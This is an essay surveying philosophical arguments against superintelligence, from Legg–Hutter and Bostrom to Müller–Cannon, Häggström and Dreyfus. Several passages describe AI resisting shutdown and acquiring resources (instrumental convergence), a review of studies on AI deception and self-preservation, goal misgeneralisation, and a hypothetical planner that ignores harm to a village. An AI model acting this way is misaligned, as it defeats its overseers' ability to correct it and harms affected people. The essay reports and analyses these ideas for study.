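# How media ecology, enactivism and continental philosophy have argued against machine superintelligence

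## Superintelligence and three traditions that doubt it

A superintelligence would be an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and many leading AI companies now say they intend to build one. Most of the debate over whether they can, and what would follow if they did, has been within computer science and analytic philosophy, which dominates philosophy in English-speaking universities. Writers in three other traditions have raised different kinds of objections. Media ecology studies technologies as environments that shape how people live. Enactivism ties thinking to the activity of a living body. The continental philosophy relevant here is mainly German and French, and ranges from the study of lived experience to present-day writing on technology. Writers in these traditions have variously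 argued that superintelligence is impossible, that it would have no mind, that it would pose no threat of its own, and that it is the wrong goal.

### What the machine is supposed to be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually expected to come before superintelligence. It means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks that people can do, though definitions differ in how much they require. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, requires human-level performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is less than the combined skill of every specialist. Its test covers ten areas of ability, including reasoning, memory and vision, each worth a tenth of the score. It leaves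 out motor skill and touch in order to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Enactivists would object to this omission because they believe there is no mind to measure apart from the moving, sensing body.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban with 71,390 signatures, sets the standard at outperforming all humans, including the best specialist in each field. Both definitions concern performance, and neither requires the machine to be conscious or to understand anything. Much of the later dispute is about whether it makes sense to suppose that a machine could perform that well without consciousness or understanding.

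The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines that improve themselves pass human intelligence and keep improving ever faster. The argument for it comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted the argument and added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

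Vinge also named two people who might prove him wrong, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. He wrote that there might never be a singularity if either had a valid case against machine minds. Penrose's case is relevant because he held that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer can compute. Searle argued that a program that manipulates symbols understands nothing, however well it performs. But Good's reasoning requires only performance, since a machine that understood nothing might still design a better machine.

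### Why alignment researchers expect danger

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, expect trouble because developers do not write down a modern system's goals. They train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and cannot fully predict what it has learned to pursue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such a mistake matters little in a toy agent, but a system that plans better than its makers would be able to hide a mistaken goal and resist correction, and competitive pressure might lead companies to give it wide access and weak safeguards.

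Two theses support the fear that such a system would do serious harm, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both their standard form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His example is a highly capable machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether a fully rational being would have to care about morality, but argues that a system could lack that part of reason and still have enormous power. The thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they want.

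Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and gain resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would stop producing them if someone switched it off, and would produce them faster with more computers. It therefore has reason to prevent the shutdown and acquire the computers, although neither is part of its goal. People are relevant to that goal only as a possible threat and as a stock of physical resources. Bostrom avoids calling the machine's reasons "drives" because nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, however good their reasons for doing so. The same machine might have no reason to expand if resources were too hard to acquire or equally powerful rivals already held them.

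The experimental evidence for this is suggestive but uneven in quality. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that bear on whether an AI system could escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies found signs of most of these properties, but in artificial settings, and the findings may not carry over to ordinary use. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating does not cover newer ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous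 behaviour in time.

### Media ecology, enactivism and continental philosophy

Media ecology grew out of the work of Marshall McLuhan, a professor of English at the University of Toronto, who argued in the 1960s that a medium changes people more through the surroundings it creates than through its content. Neil Postman, an American critic of education and television, defined the field in 1970 as "the study of media as environments" (quoted in the Media Ecology Association's *What Is Media Ecology?*). Postman liked to explain the idea with a Petri dish. In biology, a medium is a substance within which a culture grows. Replacing "substance" with "technology", he suggested, gives a principle of media ecology: a medium is a technology within which a culture grows (quoted in Strate, 2004). A media ecologist studying the printed book is therefore more interested in what happens to a society of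 readers than in what any one book contains.

Postman set up a graduate programme at New York University, and the Association publishes a quarterly, *Explorations in Media Ecology*. Two members of the school have written against the singularity: Robert Logan, a physicist at the University of Toronto who had worked with McLuhan, and Adriana Braga, who teaches social communication at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Braga and Logan (2017) use the methods of media ecology to argue that computers will not become smarter than their creators. The paper appeared in *Information*, a journal outside the field, and Logan and Braga invited articles for and against the singularity for a special issue of the journal. The resulting volume, *AI and the Singularity*, includes their work and an article on countering misinformation about superintelligence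 by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Other media ecologists see the matter differently. *A Look at the Risks and Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Comunicar*, starts from McLuhan and Postman and concludes that AI without regulation could become a lethal danger to the human species.

Enactivism is a tradition in cognitive science which holds that cognition is the activity of a living body dealing with its surroundings, not the processing of inner representations. Its founding book is *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They rejected the view that the senses deliver data, the brain builds an internal model of the world, and the model then guides action. For enactivists, perceiving is itself something an organism does. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*,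 Rafiee and Sutton (2026) give the example of touch. A hand discovers the texture of a surface by moving across it, and the vibrations it picks up depend on the speed and direction of the movement. Many enactivists add that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself going. They develop this idea through autopoiesis, the continuous self-production of a living system. Another leading enactivist is Ezequiel Di Paolo, and much of the discussion appears in the journals *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* and *Adaptive Behavior*.

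Continental philosophy is a looser grouping, a label English-speaking philosophers gave to the work of their colleagues in Germany and France. The part that concerns superintelligence begins with phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it, which Edmund Husserl founded in Germany around 1900. Martin Heidegger, who had been Husserl's assistant, argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that people are already busy in a world of things that make sense through their use, rather than first observing a neutral world and then interpreting it. He turned to technology after the Second World War, and later thinkers continued from there, including Bernard Stiegler, who led a research institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris until his death in 2020, and Yuk Hui, who trained as a computer engineer and teaches philosophy in Rotterdam. Most of these authors work in philosophy departments and make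 their main arguments in books.

Enactivism and continental philosophy share many intellectual roots. *The Embodied Mind* draws on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist who treated the body as the medium through which people experience the world, and Rafiee and Sutton also trace enactive ideas to Husserl and Heidegger. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus brought Heidegger to AI with *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he argued that programs following explicit rules lack the experience on which human intelligence rests. An enactivist and a follower of Heidegger will therefore often rely on the same premise, and a good reply to it counts against both. Media ecology is less closely related to the other two, and mainly shares their habit of explaining a thing by its surroundings.

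### Four claims

Critics from these traditions often make several objections without distinguishing them, so an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to all. Four claims need to be considered separately.

- The impossibility claim: nobody can build a superintelligence, at least not with computers.
- The no-mind claim: a machine may perform well but will not understand, mean or care about anything.
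- The no-threat claim: a machine without goals of its own cannot turn against people.
- The wrong-aim claim: the idea of superintelligence misdescribes intelligence or harms society, whether or not the machine is possible.

Different evidence bears on each claim. A machine that outdid people at nearly everything would refute the impossibility claim but not the no-mind claim, which already grants that a machine could perform that well. The no-threat claim does not follow directly from the no-mind claim. The pi machine seeks hardware because hardware yields digits, and that reasoning does not require it to care about digits the way a person cares about a child. An argument from "no mind" to "no threat" must show that sustained, flexible pursuit of a goal depends on that kind of caring. The wrong-aim claim is partly a judgement about what is worth having, so no test of a machine's abilities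 can settle it.

Rafiee and Sutton accept the no-mind claim for certain kinds of machine but reject another of these claims. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its own actions bring. He and Rafiee criticise large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next and then trained further to follow instructions and act. They argue that such models imitate patterns in what people have written and cannot evaluate their own output without an outside signal. They have a similar complaint about systems that learn only by watching. For example, a system that has learned the order of traffic lights can predict the next colour, but has nothing to fall back on when the light breaks. Yet they find a partial likeness to enactive ideas in reinforcement learning and urge AI researchers to build in more of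 those ideas, which suggests they think a computer could have what language models lack.

By late 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Dreyfus was writing about the rule-following programs of the 1960s, and Braga and Logan published their paper five years before ChatGPT's release.

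## What the two sides mean by intelligence

Alignment researchers generally use "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching goals. A system that proves an old conjecture or finishes a day's programming is plainly intelligent by that definition. Enactivists and their allies think the definition leaves out an earlier step, in which a creature finds that something is a problem for it. The two sides can therefore agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

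### Intelligence as achieving goals

Alignment researchers often cite the definition in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which draws on dozens of earlier definitions and describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and chatbots, so they included nothing about bodies or inner workings. Bostrom defines intelligence in much the same way, as skill at fitting means to ends, and keeps to that sense in *Superintelligence* (2014). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived.

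Legg and Hutter also gave their definition a mathematical form. They write the intelligence of an agent π as Υ(π):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π is anything that takes in the history so far and picks an action, whether it is a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment μ is a rule that fixes how likely each next observation and reward is, given what has already happened. The set E contains every environment whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a random string of that length almost certainly has no short program. The factor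 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about a millionth.

Because the sum covers so many environments, an agent needs breadth to score well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a very high reward at chess, but chess is a complex environment with little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher overall, since it would pick up simple patterns almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The choice of weights matters because different weights could reverse the ranking of two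 agents. No program can compute K in general, so a practical test would have to approximate the score.

The formula has no symbol for the goal, which is set by the rewards the environment gives. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but each agent would then have only one. Explaining the goal in words would exclude agents without language. So they copied animal trainers, who reward the behaviour they want. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. An agent scores well by learning to win coins and cannot raise its score by deciding that coins are not worth having.

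Legg and Hutter knew that this was artificial, since rewards do not come from the universe. They note that people judge internally whether something is good or bad, as when they feel pain on touching something hot. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. Giving the agent complete control of its rewards would make the measure meaningless, because a perfect agent could award itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. For their purposes it was enough to treat the goal system as part of the environment, but an enactivist would regard that inner evaluation as the main thing a theory of intelligence has to explain.

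They deal more briefly with understanding and consciousness, arguing that if either affects an agent's performance, the score already reflects it, and if not, it is irrelevant to building powerful machines. This position is consistent, but it does not address the claim that machines have no minds.

### Intelligence as finding the problem

Johannes Jaeger, who works in Vienna and argues from the biology of organisms, thinks AI researchers have too simple an idea of intelligence because they treat it as problem solving. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adopts a list of seven marks of general intelligence from the data scientist Herbert Roitblat:

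1. reasoning, especially drawing inferences
2. solving problems
3. learning
4. using common sense
5. setting and adjusting one's own goals
6. coping with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
7. finding new ways to represent what one knows

Jaeger holds that only reasoning, problem solving and learning have a proper formal description, and learning only where someone could state the lesson explicitly. He concludes that algorithms cannot deal with the other four, and that current AI research is therefore extremely unlikely to produce AGI.

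Most of this list is compatible with Legg and Hutter's definition, which specifies no abilities and treats intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities make an agent succeed. Common sense, a tolerance for ambiguity and new ways of representing a situation would all raise an agent's score wherever they helped. Jaeger's inference from "nobody can formalise it" to "no algorithm can do it" is also doubtful. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a cat, but neural networks trained on photographs recognise cats well. Jaeger would call this mimicry, but a good enough mimic would still get the highest score on a test that measures only performance.

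When intelligence is scored by adding up rewards, what earns a reward is fixed in advance, so an agent gets no credit for setting itself a different goal. Jaeger says that an algorithm's goals always come from the people who supply its instructions, objectives and data. He traces an organism's goals, by contrast, to the way it produces and maintains itself.

Nautilus' *What Is Intelligence?* reports a similar point by the enactivist Evan Thompson, co-author of *The Embodied Mind*. He said that living intelligence is less about solving problems than about defining them, and that living things have problems because they need to stay alive. A single cell, for example, must let some substances through its membrane and expel others as waste. Whether a chemical is food or waste depends on what the cell needs to survive, and without the cell it would be neither.

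In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Michael Cannon compares this view with the definitions from Legg and Hutter, Bostrom and Russell. He finds that those definitions all assume someone has already identified the problem. This helps him explain the familiar fear that a machine told to solve climate change might do it by getting rid of people. Such a machine would have solved the problem as stated without understanding what the people who stated it wanted. Cannon also notes that enactivists seldom speak of intelligence and prefer the word "cognition", so the two sides' theories are partly about different things.

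"Finding the problem" can mean working out what stands in the way of a goal one already has, as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine does when it identifies the off switch as a threat. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence covers this sense. The phrase can also mean judging whether the goal is worth pursuing, or having something at stake in the first place, which their definition leaves out. The difference matters for safety because a planner that never doubted its goal might be very dangerous, though it would be fairly harmless if it could not discover obstacles.

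### Does the argument for existential risk use two senses of the word?

An existential risk, in this debate, is a risk of human extinction. Cannon and his supervisor, the philosopher Vincent Müller, argue that the usual case for such a risk from AI depends on an equivocation. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case as two premises and a conclusion:

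- Singularity claim: people may realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: how intelligent a system is sets no limit on what it may pursue.
- Conclusion: such an AI puts humanity's existence at risk.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have, but more of it. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, for instance, covers "virtually all domains of interest", including ethics. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow from them.

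Müller and Cannon think that using the same sense of intelligence in both premises does not rescue the argument. If both concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up for ethical reasons, and an intellect far beyond the human one should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, playing better than humans does not by itself make a program dangerous. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because their calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account its power supply, its opponent's psychology and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move between narrower and wider views as a feature of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways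 to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. Under the argument for existential risk, this program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second. They still say that a sound argument for existential risk may exist, and that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

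The strongest reply is that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since people can, but denies that reflection would usually change them. His example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To consider preserving ecosystems instead, it would need some standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. It might switch under duress, for example if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but it would still be judging by the number of paperclips.

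Häggström replies to the Go program example that being able to consider a statement is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. When Cannon posted the paper for discussion on the online forum LessWrong, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a reader made the same point, that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

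This reply removes the equivocation, because both premises can use "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching goals across many kinds of situation, including skill at predicting people. Müller and Cannon are right that a line between permitted and forbidden thoughts would be arbitrary, but Häggström does not need one. His machine can think about ethics as well as any philosopher without those thoughts affecting how it ranks its options.

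The premises may still be false. Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal by which it judges everything else. That assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. Even if they did, people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour their survival. Müller and Cannon themselves see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best.

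A more practical doubt is that the systems companies actually build get their goals from training and may have shifting and conflicting aims, as people do. In the LessWrong discussion, the paper's authors said that anyone who appeals to instrumental intelligence should explain what it would be in real machines, beyond the standard theory of rational choice. This is a fair demand, but unstable goals are not reassuring in themselves, since a machine might replace a harmless goal with a harmful one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related criticism that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a bare theoretical possibility and then use it as though it made hostile AI likely. Häggström's reply shows that the dangerous combination is coherent, but leaves open how probable it is.

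### A planner that never questions its task

Suppose a port authority gives an AI system the task of moving as much cargo as possible. The system forecasts storms, negotiates better than the shipping lines and predicts a strike months before the union does. It is equally good at any other task it receives. It plans to build a new quay where a fishing village stands. When asked whether more cargo is worth the loss of the village, it writes an excellent essay on each side of the question and then continues planning the quay.

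Legg and Hutter would call this system extremely intelligent, and would not count its failure to question the task as a defect, because questioning it would earn no reward. Bostrom would call it a superintelligence. Häggström would see its single-mindedness as resolve rather than stupidity, and he suggests that people change their goals so readily partly because they are unsure what they want. Müller and Cannon would call it instrumentally superintelligent at most, and would doubt that a system able to foresee a strike could be unable to see a reason to stop. An enactivist who follows Thompson would say that the system has no problems of its own to solve, only the port's.

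Jaeger would call the system a tool acting on behalf of the port authority, with neither agency nor general intelligence. But he would deny that an algorithm could do all this, because a working port is what he calls a large world, where nobody has defined the problems in advance. That is a claim about what machines can do, so defining intelligence differently can't settle it. If he is wrong and someone builds the system, the villagers will be in the same danger whichever side is right about the word "intelligence".

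## Does intelligence need a skilled body?

Jaeger's doubt that an algorithm could run a port has a long history. Its best-known version came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT and later Berkeley. Dreyfus held that people cope with open-ended situations through bodily skill and a practical familiarity with their surroundings, and that nobody could turn either into rules for a computer. His emphasis shifted from the limits of the digital computer in 1965 to the lack of a human body by 2007. Computers have since done much that he thought unlikely, though seldom by the methods he was attacking.

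### From chess programs to everyday life

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. According to Brey (2001), RAND wanted him to evaluate the AI programme led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began with Simon's 1957 predictions that, within ten years, a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Dreyfus found that early successes had not led to further progress. Translation programs could look up words but had then stopped improving, after five government agencies had spent about $16 million on them. A chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

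Dreyfus thought the programs were stalling because digital computers lack three abilities that people rely on. People keep many possibly relevant facts at the edge of awareness, they can tell what is essential in a situation from what is accidental, and they tolerate ambiguity, settling what a word means only as far as the task requires. His example of the first ability is a bet on a horse race. A gambler usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results, but now and then the result depends on something else, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program could never finish examining every such possibility, but if it excluded them all, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice.

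The other two abilities let people avoid similar difficulties. A program that must pick out the essential facts before solving a problem needs a second program to identify them, and the second needs a third. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words, so a program that must fix every meaning before it starts can never start.

Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well at rote association and at simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses. They would make only slight progress with complex formal problems such as chess, and none with everyday activities such as using language. Significant progress on either would require "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the human brain.

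### Four assumptions

Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), traced the confidence of AI researchers to four assumptions, all of which he rejected:

- The biological assumption: neurons work like the on/off switches in a digital computer.
- The psychological assumption: the mind works by applying rules to separate pieces of information.
- The epistemological assumption: whether or not people follow rules, someone could write down rules that reproduce what they do.
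- The ontological assumption: the world consists of facts that each make sense independently of any situation.

An engineer need not assume that the brain or the mind works like a computer, since a machine might do the same job in a different way. Dreyfus had anticipated this in 1965 with the example of a chemical solution settling into equilibrium, a process that equations describe but that does not involve solving them. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, but thought this no help in practice because nobody knew the equations for the brain and a computer would take far too long to solve them. That left the engineer with the epistemological assumption that everything people know how to do can be expressed as rules, and so with the job of writing those rules.

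The ontological assumption matters because rules need facts to work on. Dreyfus, following Heidegger, denied that a list of facts could capture even a hammer. He explains in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that storing the fact that "its function is hammering" leaves out the hammer's relation to nails, the point of building things and the skill of using the tool.

### Skilled coping and the frame problem

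Dreyfus took his account of skill from Merleau-Ponty, who held that practice changes how a situation looks to the learner. Someone who has lived in a city for years recognises the streets and sees where to turn without consulting a stored list of directions. Dreyfus called this fluent activity skilled coping. Skilled people respond directly to what the situation calls for, and they can move towards a better position without first picturing it. In later work for the US Air Force, he and Stuart Dreyfus argued that novices follow explicit rules and perform poorly, while experts go beyond any rules they could state.

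Dreyfus took from Heidegger the idea that skilled coping depends on a background understanding of the world. A person can leave a room without thinking about the door because they are already familiar with rooms, buildings and the reasons people leave them. Dreyfus regarded this background as know-how rather than a large set of beliefs, so adding facts to a computer's memory would not supply it.

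The frame problem was Dreyfus's main evidence that something was wrong with storing facts. He described it as the problem of how a program can tell, when something changes, which of its stored facts still hold and which need updating. Suppose a robot keeps a description of a house and carries a cup of coffee from the kitchen to a desk. It must record that the cup has moved, along with the coffee, and that the desk is now a risky place to open a laptop. It must also leave a vast number of facts alone, such as the colour of the walls. Checking every fact would take too long, and the robot can't skip the irrelevant ones without first identifying them.

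Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, proposed giving programs outlines of typical situations, which he called frames. The frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would take another frame, and so on without end. A teacher in a classroom does not have this problem. The teacher ignores chalk dust in the corners, attends to chalk on the blackboard and opens a window when the room gets hot, without considering whether writing "open windows" on the board would open it. Dreyfus thought that experience had changed what the teacher notices, so the teacher does not have to search a store of facts.

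### Papert and the table-tennis robot

Dreyfus brought the body into the dispute with a 1967 article in the *Review of Metaphysics* that discussed an MIT robot with an electronic eye and a mechanical arm. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on the robot project, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert said Dreyfus did not think a computer-controlled arm could reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play table tennis. The passage he then quoted is more guarded. Dreyfus wrote that the robot took minutes to pick up a block and that a more flexible arm would need even longer calculations. In table tennis those calculations must finish before the ball arrives, so, he wrote, "the outlook is not very promising".

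Papert replied that the delay was insignificant. It came from the robot's eye, a slow type the team had chosen because it made programs easy to write and change. Different equipment would cut the delay to a fraction of a second. The same robot had already caught a ball thrown to it. Papert wrote that engineers could build a table-tennis machine "successfully (but dumbly)" by miniaturising existing military technology. He added that he had started the table-tennis story himself, as a joke.

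Papert also accused Dreyfus of two general errors. The first was comparing computers with an imaginary superhuman. Dreyfus had faulted the betting program because it would sometimes miss the decisive fact, but so does every human gambler. The second was assuming that no program could do something because Dreyfus could not imagine how. Papert answered the argument about words and contexts with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1. He admitted that resolving ambiguity in real language was a serious problem, but thought Dreyfus had done nothing to show where the difficulty lay.

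The equations show that a problem can be soluble even when its parts depend on each other. They do not answer Dreyfus's point about open-ended situations, because an algebra problem states in advance everything that bears on the answer. Papert had a stronger objection, that Dreyfus never considered size. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Papert expected any truly intelligent system to be large, because he thought intelligence came from having knowledge and operating on it. Size did turn out to matter a great deal, although today's systems get most of their knowledge from training rather than from the hundred person-years of programming he had in mind.

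### What Dreyfus said about neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus was more hopeful about neural networks than his reputation suggests. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes two rival schools of AI research. One manipulated symbols, used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other simulated interacting neurons, used statistics and took learning as its model. The brothers thought the second school might prove Heidegger right by showing that a system can behave intelligently without a theory of its world.

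A network can generalise from the same examples in countless ways, most of which would strike people as absurd. The brothers argued that to learn as humans do from its own experience, without a trainer specifying the right associations, it would have to share human needs and emotions and have a humanlike body that could be hurt. They concluded that networks, like symbolic programs, still had a very long way to go.

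In his 2007 paper, Dreyfus adopted the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of how rabbits recognize smells. When a rabbit sniffs a carrot, its whole olfactory bulb settles into a pattern of activity, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern depends on what carrots have meant to that rabbit. Learning a new smell slightly changes all the other patterns, whereas a conventional computer stores each item at its own address, so adding one leaves the others unchanged. Dreyfus thought that a creature with such a brain would not face the frame problem, because its past experience would already have shaped what it notices.

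Dreyfus now accepted that a digital computer could model this process, which removed the main obstacle he had described in 1965. The remaining obstacle was the body. A thing is significant to a creature because of the creature's needs, size, ways of moving and, in the human case, culture. A programmer would therefore have to include "a model of a body very much like ours". This model would be part of the program, not a physical body, but Dreyfus thought that computers containing such detailed models had no chance of becoming real.

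### What he got right and wrong

Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not give a computer common sense. Minsky had believed that a few million facts would be enough. The Cyc project began testing that idea in 1984, and over decades its staff entered millions of facts and rules without producing a program with general common sense.

Dreyfus was wrong to infer that digital computers would therefore fail at everyday language. In a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books, he gave the example "The book is in the pen". Readers normally take the pen to be a playpen because they know how big books and pens are, but in a James Bond film it might be a fountain pen. Almost anything people know could help settle what some sentence means, and Dreyfus doubted that anyone could spell all of it out. Nobody has, yet language models now handle such sentences easily. Dreyfus had considered writing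 rules for human knowledge and simulating the brain in detail, and thought both hopeless. Engineers succeeded by training large networks of very simple units on enormous numbers of examples, an approach he had not considered in 1965.

In the same letter, Dreyfus denied that he had offered a proof that intelligent machines are impossible. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whose review of his book had prompted the letter, apologised for overlooking the denial but wondered whether Dreyfus had kept to it. The 1965 report partly supports that doubt. In it, Dreyfus set out to show that progress has a boundary, "near or far off", and said that significant work on everyday activities must await a different kind of computer. Both were claims about the future of digital machines, and the second has proved false. Williams also asked how arguments about the human cultural world could apply to simpler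 animals. Dreyfus partly answered this in the 2007 paper, which he based on forms of coping that people share with rabbits.

#### Chess

Dreyfus's claims about chess have often been misreported. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, traced the story that he said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He had reported only that one program lost to one child in 1960. He also said that no chess program could play even amateur chess, but he was describing the programs of 1965. In 1967 MacHack, written by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat Dreyfus. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next day Dreyfus said on television that he had always held that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess.

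That is true only in a narrow sense. Dreyfus did write in 1965 that a machine could in principle calculate every possible line of a finite game. But he knew that no real machine could do so for chess, and he thought the practical alternative, a program using rules of thumb, faced a dilemma. A program that defined ideas such as "danger" simply would play crudely, while one that tried to take everything into account would get caught in a loop and be unable to play. This forecast about practical programs was mistaken, though he was right to doubt Simon's timetable, since the machine champion arrived thirty years late.

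Martin and Williams suggest that Dreyfus overlooked a way for a machine to use human skill without anyone putting it into rules. Deep Blue had a record of 700,000 grandmaster games and favored moves that had worked for strong players. They see the same method, on a larger scale, in ChatGPT. The comparison fits language models better than chess, since Deep Blue's search of some 200 million positions a second probably mattered more than its record of past games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, then beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining far fewer positions. Dreyfus had observed that good players zero in on promising moves without counting out all the alternatives, and AlphaZero does something similar on a digital computer.

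#### Robots

Table tennis proved harder for robots than Papert's remarks suggest, though easier than Dreyfus expected. By the late 1980s a robot at Bell Laboratories could play against people on a small table. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against players of varying skill, under rules modified because it could not serve. It beat every beginner and lost to every advanced player. So calculation speed was not a lasting obstacle. The arm learned its strokes through practice, mostly in simulation, which is closer to Dreyfus's account of skill than to the programs he criticised.

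Dreyfus's doubts about general-purpose robots held up for longer. He recalled Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that its builders had hoped would speak and handle objects skilfully. By 2007 it had met none of its goals and was already in a museum. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots made frequent mistakes and fell well short of a competent human cleaner, but they did far more than earlier robots had managed in what Dreyfus called micro-worlds, where programmers had decided in advance what could be relevant.

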